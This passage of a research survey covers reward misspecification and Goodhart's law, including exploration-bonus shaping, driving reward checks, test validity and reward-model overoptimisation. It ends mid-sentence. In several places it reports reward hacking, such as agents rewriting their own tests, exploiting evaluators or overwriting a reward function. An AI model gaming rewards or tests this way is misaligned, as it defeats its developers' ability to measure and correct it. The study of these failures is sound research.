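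Forbes and colleagues suggest that in this easier setting the agent learned too soon that the bonus was worthless. They want the agent to chase the bonus early on, and they consider the late repayment an advantage because it makes this worthlessness hard to discover. The method thus depends on the agent learning about the repayment slowly, since an agent that understood it from the start would have no reason to explore for the bonus.

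Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalise the method by letting the repayment happen earlier. In *generalised reward matching*, designers choose the share $m_{t,i}$ of the bonus from step $i$ that the agent repays at step $t$:

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,F_i .$$

The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and the agent can't repay a bonus before receiving it. Repaying a bonus immediately is the same as having no bonus, and repaying it on the last step gives the original method. Forbes and colleagues prove that this formula covers every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the best policy. Some of the repayment schedules they tried did better than both the plain bonus and repayment on the last step.

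### Correcting only the misleading bonuses

Long episodes make it impractical to cancel an exploration bonus with a later penalty. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an episode can last 4,500 steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step would take a penalty of more than $10^{19}$ on the last. The agents did receive penalties of about this size, and they responded by standing still.

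*Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS) changes an exploration bonus only when the bonus would otherwise make the agent prefer the wrong action. The agent separately estimates the true reward and the bonuses it can expect.

1. Suppose its current policy promises 5 in true reward and 2 in bonuses, for a total of 7.
2. Another action promises only 4 in true reward, but pays a bonus of 3 now and leads to later bonuses worth 1, for a total of 8. The bonus would make the worse action look better.
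3. The method cuts the immediate bonus from 3 to just under 2, which brings the total just below 7.
4. If the immediate bonus had been 1.5, the total would have been 6.5, and the method would have left it alone.

Similarly, the method raises a bonus if an action that is at least as good by the true reward would otherwise look worse. It can work without a final step and with bonuses that depend on future actions. It also permits rewards that no repayment schedule can produce, such as a bonus equal to the true reward. That bonus is harmless because it only doubles the reward, but repayment can't produce it because its total depends on what the agent does.

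The guarantee assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that would clearly improve if one action in one state were changed. Estimates are least accurate early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases in the corrections. All the methods in the table started from the same bonus, *random network distillation*, which rewards the agent for observations whose random features a network predicts badly.

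| Method | Runs | Game score compared with the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment on the last step | 1 per version | Never scored |
| Repayment after one step | 10 per version | Lower ($p=0.009$ normalised, $0.031$ not) |
| Bonus fading to zero, as in PIES | 20 | Lower ($p=0.059$) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher |
| ADOPS, phased in | 20 | Higher ($p=0.038$) |

The agents with a fading bonus did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero, halfway through training, and never recovered. In this game, the agents apparently still needed the bonus when removing it would have made the policy safe.

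The evidence that ADOPS beats the plain bonus is weaker than the evidence that it beats the older repairs. Forbes and colleagues tried three versions, and one result of $p=0.038$ among three would not be very surprising by chance. A version that started with half the usual bonus learned fastest, so the standard bonus probably started too large.

### Treating knowledge as part of the state

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) explains why exploration is worthwhile by modelling learning as a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, in which the state includes the agent's physical situation and everything it has observed so far. The value of such a state has two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. The *value of information* is how much more reward the agent can expect because of what it has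 learned. Searching an empty part of a maze adds value of information because it leaves less to search, but watching static adds none.

A potential can also depend on the whole history $h$, which gives a shaping reward of $\gamma\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this form always preserves the best *learning algorithm*, the one that collects the most reward on average while it learns. Any other form of bonus changes the best algorithm in some environment.

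This result suits *meta-learning*, in which developers train a learning algorithm on many tasks. In one experiment, each task had two levers, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the agent had ten pulls. The designers wanted to discourage needless switching, so they counted pulls of whichever lever paid out first. Using this count as a potential sped up meta-learning and still led to the best strategy, but using it as a direct reward taught agents to stick with that lever even when it was the worse one.

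In ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for a good policy in a single task, the potential must also be bounded and never decrease. It therefore stops rising noticeably at some point in training. After that, no policy can gain more than negligibly from it, so the policy that maximises the shaped reward is nearly optimal under the true reward.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this with 100 levers, one of which paid 10 per pull, and a discount factor of 0.9. Their potential was the number of different levers tried so far. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull earns the same shaping reward, $0.9\times100-100=-10$, so shaping no longer affects which lever it chooses. Agents with this potential tried more levers and still learned to pull the lever that paid 10 every time.

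They compared it with an *entropy bonus*, a common reward for varied behaviour. The bonus was ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. Always pulling the right lever earns 10 per step and no bonus. Cycling through ten levers that include the right one earns an average of 1 per step plus a bonus of $10\ln10\approx23$. The agents kept switching between the right lever and others.

The choice of potential still matters. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and it loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. Lidayan and colleagues used the car's distance from the lowest point in three ways:

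- As a direct bonus, the distance led the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting.
- As an ordinary potential it was safe but did not help, possibly because the car lost shaping reward whenever it rolled back.
- As a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, it helped the agent learn to reach the goal sooner.

The greatest distance reached so far can never fall, and the width of the valley limits it. Many popular bonuses do not meet these conditions. Prediction error, for instance, rises when the agent turns to a noisy television and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues replaced prediction error with two potentials. One measures how unfamiliar a state is according to a fixed model, and the other measures the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of events. In a world of eight states with a television near the start,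 a large enough weight on the ordinary curiosity bonus made agents watch the television instead of collecting the real reward. The replacement helped them find the real reward sooner.

Designers have to do this conversion by hand, and they cannot use the guarantee to predict when the potential will stop rising. Episodes must also have equal length, or the agent must receive any outstanding shaping reward when an episode ends early. Otherwise, a constant −10 per step would give the agent a reason to finish quickly. A bounded potential also eventually stops guiding the agent unless the designers refresh it. According to Bahrpeyma, researchers do not yet know how quickly an adaptive reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

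Lidayan and colleagues also criticise subtracting the whole exploration bonus at the end of an episode. This treats the agent's observations as if they had lost their value, but the agent can still use them in the next episode.

### Classifying a persistent bonus

A persistent exploration bonus, like the bonus for moving closer to a goal, can be classified as an ontological error, a shaping error, or, if a smaller $\alpha$ would fix it, a misweighting. Shaping error seems the most useful label because it points to the repairs described above.

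That answer assumes that only the final policy matters. If the designers also care about the reward an agent collects while learning, as Lidayan and colleagues do, then useful information has value, and prediction error is a proxy for that value. The noisy television is then a case of rewarding a correlate, because prediction errors usually accompany something worth learning, but the errors caused by static do not.

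The correlation between curiosity rewards and game score can be strong. Burda and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using curiosity alone, without the score, and one version scored higher than random play in 75% of the games. They suggest that game designers lead players from one novelty to the next. In a few games, though, curious agents did worse than random ones.

If the fault lies in the correlate, making the bonus potential-based only partly fixes the problem. A potential that is higher in front of the television would not make watching it the best policy, but it could still draw an untrained agent towards the screen. The 1991 proposal to reward only shrinking errors addresses the correlate itself, because errors on static do not shrink and so earn no reward.

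## Other ways of sorting proxies by what they get wrong

Researchers have made other lists of faults in rewards and measures, including lists for checking the rewards of self-driving cars and for judging school tests. Some of these lists include faults that don't fit under wrong weights, wrong features, narrow scope or bad shaping.

### Eight checks for driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) wrote eight "sanity checks" so that designers could examine a reward without relying on a particular learning algorithm. They applied the checks to rewards from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of these closely, usually by writing to the researchers for missing details. A reward that fails one of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

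| Check | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Mismatched preferences | The reward ranks a clearly worse trip above a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Undesired risk tolerance | The reward accepts more danger than people would | 9 of 9 |
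| Learnable loopholes | A trained system behaves badly because the reward encourages it | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the reward or task | 9 of 10 |

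The shaping terms included penalties for changing lanes and for straying from the middle of the lane. Both are rules of thumb, and a penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight closely studied rewards with shaping had a guarantee of safety.

The near absence of loopholes is weak evidence that the rewards were good. Designers who tune a reward by trial and error will remove any loophole they notice, but the resulting reward may work well only with the algorithm and training time they used. Knox and colleagues accept such tuning for a separate shaping reward, or when designers learn something about what they want by watching the agent.

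### A crash, a parked car and a successful trip

Knox and colleagues compared the scores that rewards gave to crashing halfway through a trip and to never leaving the parking space. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate scored the crash higher, although one of the seven was for a racing video game. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip, crashing halfway therefore earned about 500 points, and staying parked earned none.

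The risk check adds a successful trip. If $G$ is the return of a trip, there is some probability of success $p$ at which the reward is indifferent between staying parked and taking the gamble:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

With returns of −5 for parking, 10 for success and −10 for a crash, $p$ is 0.25. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than parking even if the car crashes almost three times for every success.

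One of the two rewards that scored the parked car higher was for crossing an intersection. It gave −0.01 every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. Waiting out the 20-second limit therefore scores −1. If a crossing takes five seconds, a success scores 0.75 and a crash halfway scores −10.125, so driving scores higher on average than waiting unless more than about one trip in six ends in a crash. The designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 1,750 to lower that threshold to one trip in 1,000.

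Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into kilometres per collision and compared it with rough estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues ignored discounting, which nearly all of the systems used in training, so these results apply to the task as stated and may not reflect what each system actually maximised.

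A heavy collision penalty might teach an unskilled agent never to move. To prevent this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or softening the penalty early in training and gradually restoring its true weight.

In these examples, the wrong attitude to risk is a misweighting, because a larger collision penalty fixes it. Other attitudes to risk need more than new weights. Suppose a reward measures progress as the share of the route covered. A car that always stops halfway then scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the car that cancels, but no weight on progress can express this preference, because both cars have the same expected progress.

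Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of preferences into a score from −1 to 1. They count the pairs of options that a person and the reward rank the same way, subtract the pairs they rank in opposite ways, and divide by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. Suppose the returns are 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above parking. A person who would rather park than gamble, but otherwise agrees with the reward, ranks five of the six pairs among these four options the same way, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

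This score measures how far a reward departs from someone's preferences. In a study, 11 practitioners picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to it. The score does not identify which term of the reward is faulty.

### Counting the same outcome twice

Redundancy looks like another misweighting but is harder to repair. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Let $h$ be harm to others, $d$ damage to the car in collisions, and $w$ ordinary wear. The collision term covers $h+d$ and the repair term covers $d+w$, so their sum is

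$$(h+d)+(d+w) = h+2d+w .$$

If the designers wanted $h+d+w$, the reward counts damage twice. Lowering the weight on either term would also reduce the penalty for $h$ or $w$, so no weights on the two existing terms can produce $h+d+w$. The designers have to split a term, for instance by removing the car's own damage from the collision penalty.

### Tests that measure too little or too much

Psychologists and educators face a similar problem when a test score stands in for an ability, which they call a *construct*. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the test is too broad, so something other than the construct consistently affects the scores. Rewarding a chatbot for length instead of quality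 has both problems, because the reward omits quality and depends on length.

Irrelevant influences can make a test too hard or too easy. Difficult wording in a history test makes poor readers' scores too low, while a well-known passage in a reading test makes some pupils' scores too high. This distinction is also useful for rewards, and the labels "wrong weights" and "wrong features" do not capture it. Training pushes a system to exploit irrelevant easiness, because doing so raises its reward without requiring better behaviour. Irrelevant difficulty steers a system away from good behaviour, as when reward models marked down correct answers that began by admitting doubt.

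Messick offers these categories as a guide to gathering evidence about what scores mean, and does not test how reliably people can apply them. He calls deciding what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American teaching standards included it in a broader "mathematical power". As with rewards, how an error is classified depends on what the designers say they want.

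### Mistakes about causes

A post by Mateusz on the forum LessWrong presents a typology developed at Convergence Analysis, a research organisation. It aims to cover every cause of a Goodhart failure by treating each as a mistaken belief about a causal diagram. In the diagram, an intervention affects a target, which in turn affects a measurement. Examples from earlier sections illustrate its three kinds of error:

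- **Structure.** The designer is wrong about which variables exist or which ones cause which, like someone who buys children bigger shoes to improve their reading.
- **Function.** The arrows are right, but the size or shape of an effect is wrong. A planner might assume that each diverted car adds the same delay to local streets, when the delay grows as the streets fill up.
- **Randomness.** The designer misjudges how likely different outcomes are, such as how often viewers will stay after a recommendation.

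The typology also records how each error came about. The designer may have learned the wrong diagram, learned the right one before the world changed, or broken it by intervening. The flat reward of 8 for a recommendation combined an error about randomness with a changed world, because it relied on viewers still staying 80% of the time. If noise adds to the target and no action affects the noise, misjudging it does little harm, because the best action stays the same.

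The typology is conceptual and includes no data, and one commenter on the post asked for real-world examples. It also takes people's preferences about the target as given, so misweighting fits only if we treat the weights as beliefs about how much each feature contributes to the target.

### Newer classifications

Several recent schemes classify rewards for a narrower purpose. Wang and colleagues found reward flooding in shaping rewards written by a language model, and also found that the model often misused the environment's interface, for example by confusing the codes for two actions. A third fault, shaping too weak to guide the agent, was rarer and harder to distinguish from an ordinary failure to learn. Misuse of the interface is a programming error, so the written reward differs from the intended one.

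*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a language-model agent to use tools, identifies a fault in how reward terms combine. Its reward added points for a correct answer to points for grounding, so the agent earned the grounding points even when its answer was wrong. Every intended aim had a term, but the designers wanted the aims met together, and the sum rewarded each separately. Knox and colleagues also mention this possibility, using the example of a trip that succeeds only if the car arrives without a collision, but none of their eight checks covers it.

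Other schemes sort by something besides the content of the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts failures by what the system exploits, such as surface features of an answer, the evaluator, or the surrounding files and tools. If an agent rewrites its own tests, the tests need better protection, whatever the reward formula contains. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists shaping, trial-and-error design and discounting as sources of misalignment. Discounting too steeply is a scope error because the agent then largely ignores later outcomes.

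### Matching the categories

The first five rows of the table start from the error types used so far. The remaining rows list faults that those types miss or only partly cover.

| Fault | Knox and colleagues | Messick | Mateusz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Mismatched preferences, risk tolerance | No exact match | Function |
| Omission | Missing attributes | Underrepresentation | Structure |
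| Substitution | Often unsafe shaping | Both threats | Structure |
| Scope error | Missing attributes, at best | Underrepresentation | Any, often because the world changed |
| Shaping error | Unsafe shaping, loopholes | Irrelevant variance | No clear match |
| Redundancy | Redundant attributes | No exact match | No match |
| Wrong attitude to risk | Risk tolerance | No match | No match |
| Wrong way of combining terms | No check | No match | Function |
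| Misjudged chances | No check | No match | Randomness |
| Poor design process or reporting | Trial and error, incomplete description | No match | No match |

Omission has the clearest counterparts in the other classifications, and misweighting has the weakest. Knox and colleagues detect misweighting through its effects, and Messick's two threats concern what a test includes rather than the proportions.

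### Agreement between labellers

No published study seems to have measured whether two people would give a faulty reward the same label. The closest evidence comes from related tasks. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs by AI agents. Their labels matched the benchmark's final labels 82–86% of the time on the source of the risk, but only 60–72% of the time on how the agent had failed.

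People who sorted defects in written research proposals agreed more closely. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) reports a kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.92 for real proposals and 0.85 for artificial ones on its finer categories. Even deciding whether reward hacking occurred can be difficult. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges had a kappa of 0.94 on one type of task but only 0.52 on another.

A reward's formula resembles a written proposal more than it resembles an agent's run, so labellers who share a list of aims could largely agree on whether a term is missing. Shaping is probably harder to agree on, because labellers have to decide which terms belong to the true reward, a judgement that Knox and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. One of their two doubtful cases rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane, which is shaping in some American states and a legal requirement in others.

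Behaviour alone often doesn't show which kind of error a reward contains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated robot that scored well on scratching a patient's itch, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The reward might have ignored force or given it too little weight, and an observer would have to read the formula to find out.

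### Overlaps and repairs

None of the schemes has fully exclusive categories. Knox and colleagues say their checks overlap, and the CARLA reward failed the checks on shaping, preferences and risk. Messick writes that both of his threats operate in every assessment. The causal typology comes closest, because a designer can work through structure, function and randomness in order and stop at the earliest mistake. Its account of how errors arise is less clear-cut, because according to the post, an intervention cannot strictly break a correct causal diagram, so an apparent break means the diagram left something out.

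Overlap between the categories does little harm if each one points to a repair, and the driving checks do this best. Knox and colleagues pair each check with a remedy, such as adding the missing attribute or reporting the true and shaped returns separately. Misweighting also has a direct repair, which is to change the weights, but this cannot add a missing term, and designers may rely on it too readily. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that most rewards written by language models are weighted sums and that later revisions mainly adjust the weights. This probably explains why further rounds of revision brought smaller gains.

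*Reward Blindness* (2026) proposes a more precise test for omissions. It studies models that turn questions into database queries. These models are usually rewarded for returning the right result, so the reward misses any mistake that leaves the result unchanged. The paper scores how well a reward detects each type of mistake, and recommends adding a term to the reward only if the term detects mistakes that the existing reward misses.

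*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) organises the design process around similar faults. Designers list their basic aims, find measurable outcomes for them, remove redundant outcomes, and then set the weights by asking people to compare trips. To remove redundancy, designers may replace an outcome with its causes if these are easier to measure. That can bring back the error of rewarding a means, since an agent may increase the cause without producing the outcome.

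Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether labelling faults helps to repair them. In a maze task, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time when the language model revising the rewards received only performance figures, 70.7% when it also received a list of common faults, and 86.7% when it also received an automatic diagnosis of the likely fault. The last gain was not statistically reliable. A wrong diagnosis may do harm. In a test with three runs per condition, switching off the detector for reward hacking raised success on the same task from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the model to make working rewards worse.

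## Does the type of error predict the Goodhart mechanism?

The examples so far suggest that the type of error predicts how a proxy will fail. A misweighted proxy still rewards the right things, so it should lead to a regressional failure or a mild extremal one. An omission should lead to an extremal failure, because the system pushes the missing feature to an unusual level. Rewarding a correlate should lead to a causal failure. A scope error should lead to an extremal failure by change of regime once the system leaves the region its designers checked. A positive reward cycle should also lead to an extremal failure, because nobody considered endless repetition when writing the reward.

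Nobody seems to have tested this rule directly, but it is easy to find a case that fits each pairing and another that doesn't.

| Error | Predicted mechanism | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Regressional or mild extremal | Picking the best of many independent options | Too small a penalty on lane changes |
| Omission | Extremal | The city that drains its flood defences | Picking the best of many independent options |
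| Rewarding a correlate | Causal | Buying children bigger shoes | Admitting the children with the biggest shoes |
| Scope error | Extremal | The robot that meets lava | Notifications sent to raise day-7 engagement |
| Reward cycle | Extremal | The boat race | The television with a remote control |

Misweighting and omission can both be purely regressional. Suppose each option has two qualities, $x$ and $y$, which vary independently and follow the same normal distribution, and the true reward is $x+y$. Picking the best of many options by $x+0.5y$ gives 95% of the improvement from picking by the true reward, and picking by $x$ alone gives 71%. With either proxy, stricter selection keeps raising the true reward. Omitting $y$ does serious harm only if $x$ and $y$ draw on the same limited resource, as roads and flood defences do when they share a budget. Misweighting can also do more damage than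 the rule predicts. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, for example, too small a penalty on lane changes led to a sudden drop in true reward.

A school that admits the children with the biggest shoes gets older children, who do read better. The notifications improved a measure that covered too short a period, and the remote control offered an endless source of reward, but both failures were cases of causal Goodhart.

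### Selection and intervention

These counterexamples could be rare exceptions to a useful rule. But the distinction that Manheim and Garrabrant draw between selection and intervention gives a general reason to doubt it. In one of their models, the metric depends on the goal and on a second cause $X$ that the regulator has ignored:

$$M \sim \text{normal}(X + G,\ \sigma^2).$$

The same faulty score can lead to regressional, extremal or causal failure. Suppose a reading score is the sum of reading ability, familiarity with the test format and luck, all independent and equally variable. A school that doesn't know about familiarity expects a child who scores 3 points above average to be 1.5 points above average in reading. The correct figure is 1, so the regressional effect of selecting by score is larger than the school expected. If a few children have seen the exact test before, they may take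 most of the top places, and the failure is extremal. The failure becomes causal only when somebody acts to change familiarity. For example, coaching that raises every child's familiarity by 3 points raises every score by 3 without improving reading.

Training can also be closer to selection than it looks. Developers of language models often maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the exact solution, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward:

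$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)} .$$

For a given prompt, two answers with the same reward get the same factor. So the average quality of answers with a given reward stays the same as in the original model, and only the mix of rewards changes. This is selection, so it cannot produce causal failures. Gans (2026) uses the same formula in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* and finds that it can amplify errors in a learned reward. Actual training only approximates the formula, and without the penalty nothing preserves the link between reward and quality.

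### Mechanisms in the overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared selection with reinforcement learning on the same rewards. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used these as proxies. They then either picked the best of $n$ answers by proxy score or trained a language model on that score, mostly without a penalty. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score closely followed

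$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two methods. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than selecting answers did for the same gain, but the two methods looked alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the scores at first and reached a higher peak. So in this setting, the difference between selecting answers and training on their scores mattered less than Manheim and Garrabrant's argument might suggest.

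The paper links $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and $\beta$ mostly to the extremal kind. If the proxy is the gold score $X$ plus independent normal noise $Z$, each unit of proxy improvement brings an expected gold improvement of

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)} .$$

This is always positive, so this kind of noise cannot explain a fall in the gold score. The paper attributes the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

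The paper treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. In both, the optimiser selects for something that correlates with the proxy but does not improve the goal, and random noise is the simplest example. The causal kind therefore has no separate term in the formulas. The paper uses answer length as an example of causal Goodhart. It also uses length as an example of extremal Goodhart, for the case where longer answers really are better up to a point that the training data never reached. Someone who knew only that the reward model favoured long answers could not tell which kind to expect.

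### The tail of the error

The amount of harm also depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the model $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the metric, $G$ is the goal, and the error $\xi$ is independent of the goal. The paper calls Goodhart's law *weak* when optimising the metric further becomes useless and *strong* when it becomes harmful.

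For example, suppose half of all answers are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth 0. The proxy adds a normal, exponential or power-law error to each answer's worth, and we keep only answers that score above a threshold. The normal and exponential errors have a standard deviation of 1. The power-law error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$, and its standard deviation is 0.87.

| Threshold | Good answers, normal error | Good answers, exponential error | Good answers, power-law error |
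|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, a good answer is much more likely than a bad one to reach a very high score, because it needs a smaller error and even slightly larger errors are far less likely. With exponential errors, each extra point of error reduces the likelihood by the same factor, so the share of good answers among high scorers stays constant as the score rises. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a high score is very weak evidence of quality.

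A high correlation between metric and goal gives little protection when the error is heavy-tailed. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can be counterproductive when it keeps less than a share $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the options, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This threshold is about half the options when $\rho=0.9$ and 14% when $\rho=0.99$. For it to fall to 1%, the correlation would have to reach 0.99995. Selection can go further before it does harm when the goal also has a heavy tail. In one of their examples, the harm began only when selection kept about one option in four million.

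The model applies most directly to ontological errors in which the proxy adds an irrelevant feature to the true reward. Such an error can be mild or can wipe out every gain, depending on how the feature varies across the available options, and the reward formula doesn't specify that variation.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) extend the argument to training with a KL penalty. They prove that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, some policy earns arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. If true quality has a light tail, such a policy is hardly better than the original.

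The policy achieves this by very occasionally giving answers that are enormously overrated. To add about 1 to the average reward, it can produce errors above a level $t$ with probability $1/t$. With the power-law error from the table, this requires a KL divergence of 0.37 at $t=10$ and only 0.013 at $t=1000$. With the exponential error, the required divergence rises from 0.67 to 0.99, because errors of 1,000 are so rare to begin with that producing them even occasionally changes the model a great deal.

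They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises expected quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, one reward model's scores were roughly normally distributed. An automatic search for high-scoring text found only sequences so improbable that producing the best one 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and almost no reward. These results suggest that the reward models have light-tailed errors, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

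### When the error depends on the goal

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the positive result seems to conflict with the falling gold scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors and quality are not independent. In their counterexample, quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The proxy scores every option exactly, except those with quality between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2. The very highest scores then come from mediocre options with lucky errors. However strict the selection, expected quality never exceeds 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre options the better ones need less luck, so it is 1.)

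The dependence can also be much more harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Selecting for the metric then lowers the expected goal without limit.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* works out two dependent cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and for a high threshold $m$ the expected goal is approximately

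$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m .$$

The numerator is the covariance between goal and metric, so in this case the expected value of the goal keeps rising if the two are positively correlated at the start, even though their correlation among the selected options shrinks towards zero. The paper calls this *benign* Goodhart.

In the second case, the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal. The expected goal falls towards its minimum, roughly as $1/m^{b-1}$ if the smallest error is 1, where a larger $b$ now means a lighter tail. At $m=10$ this is 0.01 for $b=3$ and 0.001 for $b=4$, so the lighter tail does more harm, the reverse of the result for independent errors. A designer would therefore need to know both the shape of the error's distribution and which options the error favours.

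A curve that rises and then falls doesn't identify the mechanism either. An extremal failure can produce one, but so can heavy-tailed noise, without any change in the relationship between metric and goal.

### The same proxy at different strengths

A misweighting can be harmless until a stronger agent finds a new policy, as when the driving agent discovered fast, rough driving. Khalaf and colleagues show that selection alone can have a similar effect. They prove that under best-of-$n$, as $n$ grows, the true reward can only keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

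Suppose we rank a model's possible answers by proxy score, and true quality equals an answer's rank, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% are worthless answers that fool the proxy. The expected quality of the best of $n$ is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\times 0.99^{\,n+1}.$$

| Answers sampled | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | Below 0.001 |

A developer who sampled four answers would find the proxy useful, while one who sampled a thousand using the same proxy would almost always get a worthless answer. A designer would therefore have to know how strong the optimisation is, as well as the type of error, to predict the mechanism.

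### An earlier mapping

Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, come closest to proposing a rule of this kind. They sort problems by the stage of design at which they arise, and place three gaps between what the designers want and what the computer runs:

- Between the designers' wishes and the best reward they could express in their chosen formalism, the failure is regressional.
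- Between that best reward and the one they actually write, it is extremal.
- Between the written reward and its implementation in code, it is causal. An agent might exploit a bug to overwrite its reward function, so that it earns reward for delivering rocks instead of diamonds.

Two of Krakovna and Kumar's extremal cases fit the tempting rule that the type of error predicts the mechanism. If a proxy leaves something out, such as whether a vase breaks, many outcomes get the top proxy score, and most of them are not what the designers want. Krakovna and Kumar class this as model insufficiency. They class the boat race as a change of regime, because following the course is a good way to score only until the agent finds the circling strategy.

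Elsewhere their mapping contradicts the rule. A wrong weight is a difference between the best reward the designers could have expressed and the one they wrote, so under the rule it should cause an extremal failure, not a regressional one. The same applies when designers reward a correlate of the goal but could have rewarded the goal itself. Omitting a feature should cause an extremal failure if the system's description of the world includes that feature, and a regressional failure if it doesn't.

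Krakovna and Kumar themselves doubted that the best expressible reward is the right dividing line between regressional and extremal failures, because a poor choice of formalism could also cause systematic, extremal errors. They also could not find a single place for adversarial Goodhart.

### A correlation that breaks

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking without reference to the type of error. Under their definition, hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. They argue that this happens because the optimised policy reaches states that the base policy rarely visits, which is close to the definition of extremal Goodhart.

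They also prove a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation, and let $\Delta$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations under the base policy. Rearranging their bound, the new policy does at least as well as the base policy on the true reward if

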